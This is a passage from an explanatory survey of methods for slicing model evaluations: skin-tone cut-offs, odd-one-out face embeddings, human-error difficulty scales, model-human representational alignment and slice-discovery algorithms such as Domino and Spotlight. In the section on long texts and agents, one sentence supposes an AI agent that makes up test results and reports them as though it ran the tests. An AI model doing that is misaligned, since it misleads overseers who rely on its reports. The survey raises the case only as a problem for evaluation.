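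One reason to ask people instead is that they can allow for lighting to some extent. Cook and colleagues tested this with photographs of eight people, each photographed with three cameras, and collected about 250 ratings per image on each of two scales. They knew the true skin colours from the instrument. The raters seemed to correct for some of the colour variation between images, but they also introduced biases related to race. Earlier research cited by Cook and colleagues found that a face's perceived race affects how light it looks, even to observers from diverse backgrounds. Averaging over more raters doesn't remove a bias they share. *Skin Deep* (2023) also found signs that annotators rate other people's skin as closer to their own, but too few of its annotators had darker skin to confirm this.

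So "perceptual" can mean two things. CIELAB approximates how people see differences between colours, whereas a rating records how they see a face, including what they believe about the person. An evaluator who wants to know how a camera's output affects a model needs the first kind of measure. If the evaluator is studying how viewers will perceive generated images, the raters' biases may be part of what they want to measure.

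### Where should the cut-offs go?

A measured colour still needs cut-offs, and Shilova, Malherbe and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness-Aware Grouping for Continuous Sensitive Variables*, show that the standard ones, 60 and 55°, can hide a disadvantaged group. Their method, FairGroups, tries many ways of dividing the plane of lightness and hue into rectangles. For each group k it computes

Φ(k) = (rate of positive predictions in group k) − (rate for everyone),

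and it picks the division with the largest sum of Φ(k)² weighted by group size. The weighting discourages it from singling out a handful of unusual faces.

Shilova and colleagues tested the method on a model that predicted whether annotators had labelled women in celebrity photographs "attractive". They chose this label as an illustration because it was known to be biased. Under the standard cut-offs, one of the four groups received the label unusually rarely and another received it at about the average rate. After FairGroups moved the second group's boundaries, its rate was about 20 percentage points below the average.

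As a check, the researchers took the boundaries fitted to the celebrity photographs and applied them to FFHQ. The weighted sum was 0.102, compared with 0.082 for the standard cut-offs and 0.105 for boundaries fitted to FFHQ itself. The pattern therefore held on new faces, although both tests used the same prediction model. The test measured how often people received a label, not how often the label was wrong.

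Fitted boundaries make results harder to compare, because a different model or task may call for different groups. An auditor could use fitted boundaries to look for problems and fixed ones to track a product across versions.

### Learning axes from the odd one out

Measuring how alike two faces look requires human judgments, so Andrews, Joniak and Xiang (2023), in *A View From Somewhere*, showed people three faces at a time and asked which person looked least like the other two. They recruited 1,645 annotators through the online marketplace Amazon Mechanical Turk and collected 638,180 usable judgments on 4,921 faces. The annotators did not have to name a race, gender or any other attribute. The third face gives context for comparing the other two. For example, a young man and an older man may look alike beside a woman, but less so beside another young man.

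The researchers trained a neural network to describe each face by a list of numbers, one for each dimension. The similarity of faces i and j is the sum of the products of their values,

sim(i, j) = Σ w_id · w_jd, summed over the dimensions d,

so it is large when both faces have high values on the same dimensions. The probability that someone picks face k as the odd one out then depends on how similar the remaining two are:

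P(k) = exp(sim(i, j)) / [exp(sim(i, j)) + exp(sim(i, k)) + exp(sim(j, k))].

Suppose three faces A, B and C have pair similarities of 2, 1 and 0.

| Remaining pair | Similarity | exp(similarity) | Odd one out | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 2 | 7.39 | C | 67% |
| A and C | 1 | 2.72 | B | 24% |
| B and C | 0 | 1.00 | A | 9% |

Only the differences between the similarities matter, so adding 10 to all three would leave the probabilities unchanged. Training adjusts the network to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible. It also penalises large and negative values, which pushes most values towards zero and makes the dimensions easier to interpret.

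The network could use 128 dimensions, but only 22 had values well above zero. To interpret them, the researchers sorted the faces along each dimension and asked people to describe what was changing. Although the method avoided category names, several dimensions matched familiar categories, including male, female, Black, white, East Asian, South Asian, elderly and young. These dimensions represented the categories as matters of degree. Other dimensions corresponded to wide faces, baldness or facial hair. Two reflected smiling and neutral expressions, even though annotators had been told to ignore expression.

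Eight of the 22 dimensions have a correlation above 0.9 with another dimension, so an evaluator who sliced by every dimension would sometimes test nearly the same split twice. The number of dimensions also varied between training runs and depends on the strength of the penalty, which the researchers chose.

An evaluator can place a new face on these axes by running it through the network, and people can place faces on them too. Andrews and colleagues asked annotators to position 20 new faces along the sorted rows without telling them what the rows represented. The similarities calculated from these placements had a correlation of 0.83 with the network's. The researchers also used the dimensions to classify faces and compare datasets, but not to break down another model's errors, so it is an open question whether failures are related to these axes.

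### Whose perception is it?

The network correctly predicted 61.9% of the judgments held back from training, compared with 33% for random guessing. People disagree about many triplets, so perfect accuracy is impossible. To estimate the highest achievable accuracy, the researchers collected 22 to 25 judgments on each of 1,000 separate triplets. Always choosing the most popular answer would have been right 65.5% of the time. The true limit is probably slightly lower, because small samples tend to overstate the leading answer's share. On these triplets, the network scored 62.0%, while a network trained on labels for age, gender and ethnicity scored 55.9%.

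Some of the disagreement is systematic. In a second version of the model, each annotator has a mask, a set of weights between 0 and 1 that represent how much each dimension matters to that person. The model multiplies both faces' values by the weights before comparing them, so annotator a's similarity is

sim_a(i, j) = Σ m_ad² · w_id · w_jd.

Suppose the faces in the table differ in age and face width, with values A = (√2, 1), B = (√2, 0) and C = (0, 1). The similarity is then 2 for A and B, 1 for A and C, and 0 for B and C. For an annotator whose weights are 0.5 for age and 1 for width, the similarity of A and B falls to 0.5² × 2 = 0.5, while the others stay the same. B becomes the most likely odd one out, at 51%, and C drops from 67% to 31%.

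With masks, two versions of the model scored 66.5% and 67.4% on the 1,000 triplets. They could exceed 65.5% because that limit applies only to a model that gives everyone the same answer. On 56 new faces, accuracy was 61.7% with the right masks but 52.8% when the researchers randomly swapped the annotators. The model without masks scored 57.5% on those faces, so using somebody else's mask was worse than using none.

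The masks also varied with annotators' backgrounds. Using only the masks, a simple classifier could tell the two largest nationality groups apart with an AUC of at least 0.86, and it did about as well for ancestry. Andrews and colleagues acknowledge that their pool of annotators was unbalanced. If most judgments come from a few countries, the shared dimensions will mostly reflect what people there notice. A trait can also be missing from the dimensions because the photographs hardly vary in it. The researchers tried to choose diverse faces, but they had to rely on estimated ethnicity, age and gender.

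### Using human mistakes to set a scale

Human performance can also provide a common unit for things that have none. Engineers often test image models on photographs they have blurred, faded or covered with noise. Each distortion has its own setting, and there is no obvious way to say how much blur equals a given amount of noise. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, compare them by how much they reduce human accuracy. For each condition, meaning one distortion at one setting, they calculate

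Δ = (l̄_d − l̄_u) / s_u.

Here l is a person's accuracy p converted to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). The two averages are for distorted and undistorted images, and s_u is the standard deviation for undistorted images. Suppose the averages correspond to accuracies of 80% for distorted images and 95% for undistorted ones, and s_u is 0.5. Then Δ = (1.39 − 2.94)/0.5 ≈ −3.1. A noise setting with the same Δ counts as equally severe, even if the images look different.

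Xu and colleagues applied this to existing data in which people had sorted pictures into 16 categories under 65 conditions. Statistical clustering divided the conditions into four levels of difficulty. At the hardest level, people did no better than chance, so the researchers left it out when comparing models with people.

They then checked whether models failed on the same images as people and gave the same wrong answers. Under moderate distortion, convolutional networks, an older design that relies on small local filters, made more human-like errors than vision transformers, which relate distant parts of an image directly. Under severe distortion the order reversed, which pooling all the conditions would have hidden. Models trained on both images and text ranked highly at both levels.

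However, only four people took part in each condition. If their scores vary as much as scores on undistorted images do, Δ has a standard error of about 0.5 from that variation alone, and a condition near a boundary could easily belong on the other side. The scale also does not capture distortions that affect only machines, because a change too faint for people to notice has a Δ near zero even if it makes a model fail completely.

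### Long texts and AI agents

Such axes are harder to build for long texts or for records of what an AI agent has done. A scale based on human mistakes is probably the easiest to adapt, since it needs only tasks with checkable answers and people willing to attempt them. But if each task takes an expert a day, even four people per condition would be expensive.

Odd-one-out judgments would be expensive too. If annotators compared three 1,000-word answers, reading 250 words a minute, each judgment would take 12 minutes. At the $15 an hour that Andrews and colleagues paid, 638,180 judgments would cost about $1.9 million. A smaller study might be enough, since their network scored 58.6% on the 1,000 triplets after training on only 72,000 judgments. Collecting that many judgments of text would cost about $216,000.

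A larger difficulty is deciding what similarity means. Two answers can be similar in topic, tone or reasoning, and annotators without guidance may each judge something different. Telling them to compare only the reasoning would help, but then the evaluator has chosen the axis in advance, much as with a named category. Readers may also be unable to see the difference that matters, since a report from an agent that ran its tests can look almost the same as one from an agent that made up the results.

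## Do models divide inputs the way people do?

If models grouped inputs as people do, the choice of axis would matter little, because slices based on human words, human perception or a model's own activations would contain much the same inputs. Researchers can test whether models do group inputs this way by giving people and a model the same task and comparing how each sorts the inputs.

Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024), in *Dimensions Underlying the Representational Alignment of Deep Neural Networks with Humans*, compared people with VGG-16, an image classifier from 2014, on the odd-one-out task that Andrews and colleagues had used for faces. The human choices were 4.7 million published judgments on photographs of 1,854 objects. To get the network's choices, the researchers calculated the similarity of two images from the activations in its second-to-last layer, again as a sum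 of products. In each set of three, the image left out of the most similar pair was the odd one out. They generated 20 million such choices, then fitted dimensions to the human choices and to the network's, much as Andrews and colleagues had done. The human choices needed 68 dimensions and the network's needed 70.

Two experts rated every dimension without knowing whether it came from people or a network. They called a dimension semantic if it reflected what things are (food, technology), visual if it reflected how they look (round, green), and mixed if it reflected both. Semantic dimensions dominated among those from people, while the network had far more visual and mixed ones. Other networks showed the same tendency, though it was weaker in CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions.

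The network's similarities correlated at 0.55 with the human ones. A few of its dimensions matched human dimensions fairly well, with correlations of up to 0.80, but even these differed in what they included. On the "animal" dimension, the network had very low values for some pictures of animals and high values for cages and mesh. An evaluator who used this dimension to test a model on animals would leave out some animals and include some cages. The usual checks on a label, such as heat maps, images generated to maximise a dimension, and edits to colour, shape and background, all seemed to support the labels, but none of them involves looking for animals that the dimension misses.

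Mahner and colleagues also removed one dimension at a time to see which ones each choice depended on. In a sizable fraction of cases, people and the network made the same choice but relied on different dimensions. Suppose the pictures show a green frog, a green lizard and a red ball. A person might pick the ball as the odd one out because the other two are animals, and a network might pick it because the other two are green. If the pictures instead showed a green frog, a brown dog and a green cup, the same reasons would lead the person to pick the cup and the network to pick the dog.

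### A closer match on rocks

VGG-16 is an old model, and newer ones can rate similarity directly. In *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space*, Sanders, Dickson and colleagues (2025) used vision-language models, which accept both images and text. They asked the models to rate the visual similarity of all 64,620 pairs of 360 rock photographs on a scale of 1 to 9.

The researchers used multidimensional scaling to turn each model's ratings into a map. The map gives every rock a position in eight dimensions, so that the order of the distances between rocks matches the order of the ratings as closely as possible. Because the axes of such a map point in arbitrary directions, they rotated, shifted and stretched each map to fit one based on human ratings, then compared the two maps one dimension at a time. They did the same for CLIP and for ResNet-50, an ordinary image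 classifier, using distances between embeddings in place of ratings.

| Correlation with the human dimension | GPT-4o | Qwen2.5-VL-72B | CLIP | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lightness | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| Grain size | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| Shininess | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| Rough or smooth texture | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| Red or green hue | 0.32 | 0.75 | 0.09 | 0.01 |

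Rotating a map to fit another always produces some agreement, but eight random coordinates fitted to 360 rocks would typically reach a correlation of only about 0.15. GPT-4o's weak result for hue was partly due to the map having only eight dimensions. With ten, the correlation rose to 0.80, so the information was present but spread across more dimensions.

The maps also helped predict how people classify rocks. People in an earlier experiment had learned to sort rocks into ten geological types. According to a standard theory, they do this by comparing a new rock with the examples they remember, and similarity falls with distance d as exp(−c·d). The theory explained 89.1% of the variation in people's answers when the distances came from GPT-4o's map, and 83.5% when they came from the map based on human ratings. Sanders and colleagues suggest that the model's ratings are less noisy, which is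 plausible because most pairs had only one or two human ratings. But when they added five more rated dimensions and fitted a weight for each dimension, the advantage nearly disappeared (92.7% against 92.1%). Qwen's map matched the human dimensions best on average, but with it the theory explained only 75.7% of the variation in the simpler test.

These results are compatible with those for VGG-16. ResNet-50, the model most like VGG-16, also had the weakest match. The task was different too, because Sanders and colleagues asked about visual similarity. Most people know little about rocks beyond how they look, while everyday objects have names and uses that can matter more than appearance.

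If models can stand in for human raters, perceptual spaces become much cheaper to build. *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* (2025) has already collected about 35,000 odd-one-out judgments from each of 77 language models. But a space built from one model's judgments may miss the same things as the model under test.

Agreement also depends on which inputs the researchers choose. *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives* (Guo, Schütt and colleagues, 2026) compared six networks with the same architecture but different training. On randomly chosen computer-generated faces, all seen from the front, the networks predicted people's similarity judgments about equally well. The researchers then searched for pairs of faces on which the networks disagreed. On these pairs, two of the networks did significantly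 worse than the other four, and even the best fell further short of the highest accuracy possible, given how consistent people's judgments were, than it had on the random pairs. A high average correlation with people is therefore weak evidence that a model will match them on unusual inputs, which may be the ones an evaluator most wants to test.

### Can people recognise a model's features?

Another approach is to start from the model's features and ask whether people can make sense of them. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders to extract features from six vision transformers. Two, ViT-S and ViT-B, were trained on labelled images. The other four were foundation models, trained for general use on images alone (DINOv2 and DINOv3) or on images with text (CLIP and SigLIP). The analysis covers about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

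Earlier studies showed participants example images and asked which of two new images would also activate the feature. Colin and colleagues found a flaw in this design. When they replaced the strongest examples with nearly uninformative ones, participants still chose correctly 60% of the time for one model and 54% for another, apparently by working out what the feature did not represent.

In the new study, participants saw a feature's strongest examples, with heat maps of where it was active, and then clicked where they expected it to be active in a new image. Let p be the share of the image with lower activation than the clicked spot, and p_μ the same share for a spot of average activation. A click above the average scores

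s = 0.5 + 0.5 · (p − p_μ)/(1 − p_μ).

If p_μ is 0.6 and someone clicks on a spot with p = 0.9, the score is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3/0.4 = 0.875. A spot of average activation always scores 0.5, so scores can be compared across features that cover areas of different sizes.

Other participants described features in their own words and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The researchers used CLIP to measure how well each description matched the strongest examples (chance was 0.19). They used a language model to measure how similar different people's descriptions were.

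| Model | Location score | Fit of descriptions | Agreement between people | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

All four foundation models scored below the similarly sized ViT-B on all three measures of interpretability. ViT-B learned from categories that people had named, which may have given it an advantage. Participants were most confident about DINOv2, although it came last on location and agreement. An evaluator can't rely on a feature label just because the person who wrote it felt confident.

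Colin and colleagues then found that models tended to be more interpretable when their features covered smaller areas and when they matched people's coarse judgments, such as whether a buffalo is more like a spider or like grass. Interpretability was not associated with performance on classification and other visual tasks, with attending to the same parts of an image as people, or with matching people's fine-grained judgments, such as how alike two species of butterfly look. A model can apparently match people on visual detail and still have features they struggle to name.

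The evidence for coarse judgments is only suggestive, because it comes from six models and the researchers calculated more than two dozen correlations. Those with coarse judgments had p-values of about 0.03 on one dataset and were not significant on another. Only the link between small feature areas and well-fitting descriptions would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction.

### The same answers from different rules

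People and models can also give the same answer to a reasoning problem for different reasons. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, using ConceptARC, a set of 480 puzzles about simple ideas such as "inside and outside". Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a change, and the solver has to apply the same change to a new grid. Three models from 2025 (OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4) received the grids as numbers representing colours and had to state the rule as well as the answer. People saw the grids as images.

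With access to programming tools, o3 solved 75.6% of the puzzles, slightly more than people (73%). But about 27% of its correct answers came with a rule that was wrong or missed the intended idea. The share was also about 27% for Gemini, 19% for Claude and 7% for people.

In one puzzle, the intended rule was to output the colour in the middle. Claude's rule was to find the least common numbers, sort them and return the second smallest, and it gave the right answer. Suppose the grid is a row of three colours numbered 3, 5 and 8, so that both rules give 5. If the row is 5, 3, 8 instead, the intended rule gives 3 but Claude's still gives 5. An evaluator who slices the results by intended concept would count the first answer as evidence that the model understands "middle". Reordering or renumbering the colours would expose the difference.

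A model may not have solved a puzzle using the rule it stated, but its answer followed from that rule in over 90% of the cases that Beger and colleagues checked. The comparison with people is less certain because, for about 19% of correct human answers, the rule was missing or too unclear to classify. If all of these rules had missed the intended idea, the human figure would be about 26%, almost the same as o3's. People might also have used more number-based shortcuts if they had seen numbers.

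When the models received the puzzles as images, accuracy instead understated how often they found the intended rule. The accuracy of o3 fell to 29.2%, but it stated the intended rule for 40.0% of the puzzles. It often produced the wrong grid despite stating the right rule, partly because the models had trouble determining the size of the grids.

### Questions that only models find hard

Vision is still a weak point for much newer models. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. One asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries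 and close variants of a question. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less with perception than with text.

The researchers kept a starting question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong at least once and a failure would seem absurd to a person, so these figures don't estimate how often models fail at easy tasks in general. The 73% also depends on how many of the questions involve images. Still, *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) found a similar weakness on a separate set of visual puzzles. Of 8,573 failed attempts by 24 models, 53% were perception errors, such as missing a decisive detail, and 5% were abstract reasoning errors.

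A difficulty scale based on human mistakes, like the one Xu and colleagues built for distorted photographs, would put nearly all the questions in Humanity's First Exam at the easy end. Slicing by that scale would therefore do little to separate the questions models get wrong from those they get right.

### Concepts that have no name

One way to think about these mismatches is with two overlapping sets, which the researcher Been Kim proposed in 2022: H, the concepts people have, and M, the concepts machines have. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) give a likely example of a concept that is only in M. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo surprised human experts with a move against the champion Lee Sedol and went on to win the game. Hewitt et al. argue that nobody yet understands the general idea behind the move.

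Concepts that people and models seem to share may also differ, as with the "animal" dimension that included cages. Hewitt and colleagues therefore propose coining new words for machine concepts. For example, OpenAI found a unit in a language model, known as the "sentiment neuron", that roughly tracked whether a text was positive or negative. Calling the concept "sentiment_M" would remind researchers that it probably differs from what people mean by sentiment. A word is also easier to reuse and combine than a paragraph of description.

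Hewitt and colleagues argue that new words are useful even if existing words could describe the same things at greater length. They point out that English speakers could manage without "house", but would have to describe one every time and would have no easy way to form "houseboat".

New words would be useful when an evaluator finds a slice with many errors that no ordinary phrase describes. "Animal_M" is a more accurate label than "animal" for a group that includes cages. But a name doesn't explain what the slice contains, so people would first have to learn the concept from examples. There is some evidence that they can from another study, in which researchers taught four chess grandmasters new concepts extracted from the chess program AlphaZero. All four had won world titles, so the result is weak evidence of how well ordinary users or auditors would do.

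### Are capable models converging?

Hewitt and colleagues assume that people and machines have different concepts. An opposing view is that the differences will shrink as models improve. Its best-known form is the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. It holds that more capable models represent the world in increasingly similar ways, even when one learns from images and another from text. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence, which includes similarity to the human brain, "already overwhelming", but says there is no consensus on what the models are converging to.

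*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that some of the apparent convergence comes from how researchers measure it. A common measure, CKA, compares the whole pattern of similarities among inputs between two networks. If each network produces d activations for each of n inputs, the score for two unrelated networks grows roughly in proportion to d/n, so larger networks look more alike by chance. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two networks with 12 layers each have 144 pairs of layers, while two with 48 have 2,304, and the best of 2,304 chance scores will usually be higher.

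A different measure compares which inputs two networks place close together. For each input, it counts how many of the k nearest neighbours in one network are also among the k nearest in the other. With n inputs, the share expected by chance is k/(n − 1), regardless of the networks' size. For 10 neighbours among 1,001 inputs, that is 1%.

To correct for chance, the researchers shuffled the inputs so that each one in the first network was paired with an unrelated one in the second. They recalculated the score for many shuffles, repeating the search for the best layers each time, and treated the real score as zero if shuffled data often scored as high. After this correction, the trend towards greater overall similarity in larger models largely disappeared. Models still tended to place the same inputs near each other, even when comparing image models with text models, but the distances between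 those inputs no longer matched.

The dispute isn't settled. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) argues that correcting the best match across layers can itself remove the trend in overall similarity, so models may be converging by that measure after all. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that the measures compare different things, so a contrast between them is hard to interpret.

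Models with similar representations may still reason differently. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) studied language models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. The models were most alike in how they processed the input, before they reached a decision, and on hard problems, where their reasoning failed. Much of the similarity may come from their shared architecture, because untrained models scored 0.864 on CKA, a measure of representational similarity, compared with 0.612 for trained ones.

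Agreement about neighbours would still be useful to an evaluator, because a small group of similar inputs found with one model's embedding would probably also be close together in another's. But one model could fail on the group while the other doesn't. For example, two models could place the same chest X-rays close together and still make different predictions about which patients have a collapsed lung.

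## Can algorithms find failing groups that people then describe correctly?

An evaluator who doesn't know where a model fails can try slice discovery, the kind of search that led Olesen and colleagues to chest drains. The algorithm looks for errors among inputs that lie close together in some embedding, so the groups it finds depend heavily on which embedding is used. A person then usually describes what the members of each group have in common.

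### How Domino finds and names a slice

*Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes a three-step method. The first step is to embed every input with a model trained on pairs of inputs and texts. For photographs, the paper uses CLIP, which places a picture of a race car close to the words "race car".

The second step sorts the inputs into clusters with a mixture model, which assumes that each input came from one of several clusters. Within cluster j, the embeddings z form a bell-shaped cloud around a centre, and the true labels y and the tested model's predictions ŷ each have their own frequencies. Fitting the mixture model means finding the centres, spreads and frequencies that make

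Σ_i log Σ_j P(j) · P(z_i | j) · P(y_i | j)^γ · P(ŷ_i | j)^γ

as large as possible, where i runs over the inputs and j over the clusters. If the weight γ were 0, this would be ordinary clustering by appearance. A larger γ puts more emphasis on grouping inputs that share a label and a prediction, such as cars that the model missed.

Suppose the model missed the car in a photograph that could belong to either of two equally large clusters of cars. The photograph's embedding fits the first cluster 100 times better, but the model misses only 10% of the cars in the first cluster and 80% of those in the second. With γ = 1, the miss favours the second cluster by 8 to 1, which isn't enough to outweigh the embedding, so the photograph joins the first. With γ = 10, the miss favours the second cluster by 8¹⁰ to 1, or about a billion to one, so the photograph joins the second.

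Eyuboglu and colleagues set γ to 10. The embeddings still strongly affect the clusters at this setting because, even after large embeddings are compressed to 128 coordinates, small differences across the coordinates add up. A photograph that lies half a standard deviation from the centre on every coordinate has a density about nine million times lower than one at the centre. They advise users to lower γ when the slices seem incoherent and to raise it when the model does well on them. Domino fits 25 clusters and returns the ones where predictions and labels differ most.

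Domino's third step is to describe the slice. It subtracts the average embedding of the slice's most common class from the average embedding of the slice, which leaves what distinguishes the slice from that class in general. It then returns the phrase whose embedding best matches the difference. For one set of photographs, the candidate phrases were "a photo of" followed by each of 10,000 common English words, so Domino could return "snow" but not "stop signs half covered by snow".

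Stanford AI Lab's *Discovering systematic errors with cross-modal embeddings* shows slices that an algorithm found for a widely used image classifier, including photographs taken from inside a car and photographs of race cars. In the post's example, the driverless-car company Waymo may not mind if a model misses car interiors, but a broadcaster that shows Formula 1 would mind a lot if it missed race cars.

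### How often does it recover a known weakness?

To measure this, Eyuboglu and colleagues trained 1,235 models to have known weaknesses. They made a subgroup rare in the training data, gave many of its members wrong labels, or created a misleading correlation like the one between collapsed lungs and chest drains. Domino recovered 36% of the planted slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. On photographs, its top description was the slice's exact name or a synonym in 35% of rare slices, 41% of correlation slices and 39% of slices with wrong labels.

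The 36% could be too low as a guide to practice, because a method gets no credit for finding any real weaknesses that nobody planted. It could also be too high, because the scoring uses whichever returned slice best matches the planted one, and an evaluator who doesn't know the answer would have to pick that slice out from the rest.

A much simpler method also did better on correlation slices. It sorts the inputs by true label and prediction, so all the false negatives end up together. If a model relies on chest drains to detect collapsed lungs, many of the cases it misses will have no drain, so the false negatives will already resemble the slice of collapsed lungs without drains.

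### Searching the model's own activations

Other methods use the tested model's activations as the embedding. *No Subclass Left Behind* (Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) introduced GEORGE, which takes activations from the layer just before the output and clusters them separately within each class. It then trains a new model to do well on the cluster where it performs worst.

d'Eon, d'Eon and colleagues (2021), in *The Spotlight*, search for one region at a time. A spotlight has a centre μ and a tightness τ, and it gives an input with activations x_i the weight

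k_i = max(1 − τ‖x_i − μ‖², 0).

The weight is 1 at the centre and falls to 0 at the edge. If ℓ_i is the model's loss on input i, the algorithm moves and resizes the spotlight to maximise the weighted average loss,

Σ k_i ℓ_i / Σ k_i, subject to Σ k_i ≥ S.

Without the minimum size S, the spotlight could shrink to the single worst input. The researchers set S to 2% of the data for images and 5% for other kinds of data. They couldn't see what the inputs had in common when spotlights were much smaller, and much larger ones covered too much of the data.

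They tried this on a model that classified Amazon reviews as positive or negative. The first spotlight picked out reviews in Spanish. The model had been trained only on English and consistently classified these reviews as negative. Sorting by loss would not have shown this, because the reviews with the highest loss were nearly all mislabeled ones, such as a complaint about a "waste of money" that came with four or five stars.

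The pattern was harder to see in reviews than in photographs. Reading the top reviews didn't reveal it, so the researchers looked for words that were unusually common in each spotlight. On a question-answering model, the method found the two topics with the highest loss but little else. One difficulty was that the model produced a separate output for each piece of text and had no obvious single embedding for the whole.

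*Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (Plumb, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) introduces PlaneSpot, which compresses the activations to two coordinates, adds the model's confidence as a third, and clusters the result. PlaneSpot ranks the clusters by error rate times number of errors, which favours large groups over tiny ones.

### The embedding decides what can be found

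Sohoni and colleagues argue for using the model's own activations. Suppose a model classifies faces as blond or not blond, and its activations have the same distribution for blond men and blond women. Its answer depends only on the activations, so the model must be equally accurate for both groups. If it does worse on blond men, their activations must be distributed differently from those of blond women.

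The argument is sound but guarantees very little, because the difference may be only that more of the men fall on the "not blond" side of the model's boundary, where they are mixed with women whose hair is in shadow. An algorithm that finds this region has found errors, but it has not separated the men from the women.

Sohoni and colleagues ran GEORGE on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs in which 6% of the blond people are men. The cluster that best matched blond men contained 88% of them, but only 14% of its members were men, so few people would describe it as a group of men. When the researchers used BiT instead, an image model trained separately on a very large collection, the best-matching cluster was 93% men and contained 68% of the blond men.

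On the other three datasets, however, GEORGE worked better with the tested model's own activations. One of these models classified skin lesions as benign or malignant. About half the photographs of benign lesions showed a brightly coloured patch, which made them easy to classify. The activations separated photographs with and without a patch almost perfectly. In 70% of the runs, they also separated out a group of benign lesions that had mostly needed a biopsy. The model's AUC was 0.957 overall but only 0.875 when the benign lesions were limited to those that had needed a biopsy.

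Eyuboglu and colleagues compared embeddings on a much larger set of planted slices, measuring what share of a discovered slice's top ten members belonged to the planted slice. For photographs, this share was almost 15 percentage points lower with the tested model's activations than with CLIP or BiT. The difference was much smaller for correlation slices, which makes sense because a model that relies on chest drains has to represent them.

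The opposite problem arises when a model doesn't use a feature that distinguishes two groups. In an example from d'Eon and colleagues, a model is meant to tell land birds from water birds but has learned to rely on the background. Its activations would mostly represent the background, so a spotlight could do little to separate the two kinds of bird.

Outside embeddings also miss some properties of the data. CLIP is likely to represent X-rays poorly, so Eyuboglu and colleagues trained replacements on X-rays paired with radiologists' reports. If radiologists never mention some property of an image, such an embedding is unlikely to capture it.

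Plumb and colleagues studied these gaps with artificial pictures of coloured shapes, which let them control exactly where a model failed. All the methods they tested were less likely to find a weakness when it depended on whether a square was above or below the middle of the picture. They then repeated the comparison on photographs of everyday scenes.

| Method | Embedding | Planted weaknesses found in shapes | Planted weaknesses found in photographs |
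|---|---|---|---|
| PlaneSpot | Tested model, two coordinates | 88% | 48% |
| Spotlight | Tested model | 79% | 14% |
| Domino | CLIP | 64% | 38% |

The drop is larger than it looks, because the researchers used a more lenient standard for photographs. For the shapes, a weakness counted as found only if groups that each lay at least 80% inside it together covered at least 80% of it. For photographs, both thresholds were 50%. All the methods did worse when a model had several weaknesses, and many failures came from merging two weaknesses into one group.

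Between 2% and 9% of the groups these three methods returned for the shapes matched no real weakness. Plumb and colleagues couldn't calculate this figure for the photographs, because a model trained on real images may have weaknesses that nobody knows about.

### Following neighbours instead of drawing a circle

Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, start by linking each input to its k nearest neighbours in an outside embedding. Let q_ij be 1 if input j is among the nearest neighbours of input i, and 0 otherwise. The manifold compactness of a slice is

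(1/|S|) Σ q_ij, summed over all pairs i and j in the slice,

where |S| is the number of inputs in the slice. This is the average number of a member's nearest neighbours that are also in the slice. If each of 50 photographs has 8 of its 10 nearest neighbours among the other 49, the compactness is 8.

The algorithm gives each of the n inputs a weight w_i between 0 and 1 and maximises

Σ w_i ℓ_i + λ Σ w_i w_j q_ij, subject to Σ w_i ≤ αn.

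The first term rewards high loss and the second rewards closely linked inputs, so a larger λ gives more weight to coherence. In Domino, a larger γ gives more weight to errors. The limit α sets the size of the slice. Because the method follows links from one input to the next, it can in principle find a long or curved group that wouldn't fit in a round spotlight.

Yu and colleagues tested it on 886 planted slices from the benchmark that Domino's developers published. The table gives the share of each slice's top ten members that belonged to the planted slice.

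| Method | Correlation slices | Rare slices | Slices with wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manifold compactness | 47% | 61% | 61% |
| Domino | 36% | 53% | 52% |
| Spotlight | 32% | 29% | 43% |
| PlaneSpot | 26% | 18% | 29% |

PlaneSpot came first in the tests its own developers designed but last here, so none of these rankings can be relied on for a new model. The manifold method also had the highest compactness, but it optimises for compactness, so the shares in the table are better evidence that it works.

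The method needs only the loss on each input, so it can also handle tasks other than classification. For a pedestrian detector tested on driving scenes, it found a slice of photographs taken at night, on which the detector scored 54%, compared with 71% overall.

It also found a slice of toxic comments that a moderation model classified correctly only 25% of the time, compared with 61% for all toxic comments. To learn what the comments in the slice had in common, the researchers gave ChatGPT ten of them and ten from the toxic comments as a whole. They then read the slice and agreed that most of its comments were favourable towards minority groups. Their reading supports the description but doesn't establish that the model misses most toxic comments of this kind.

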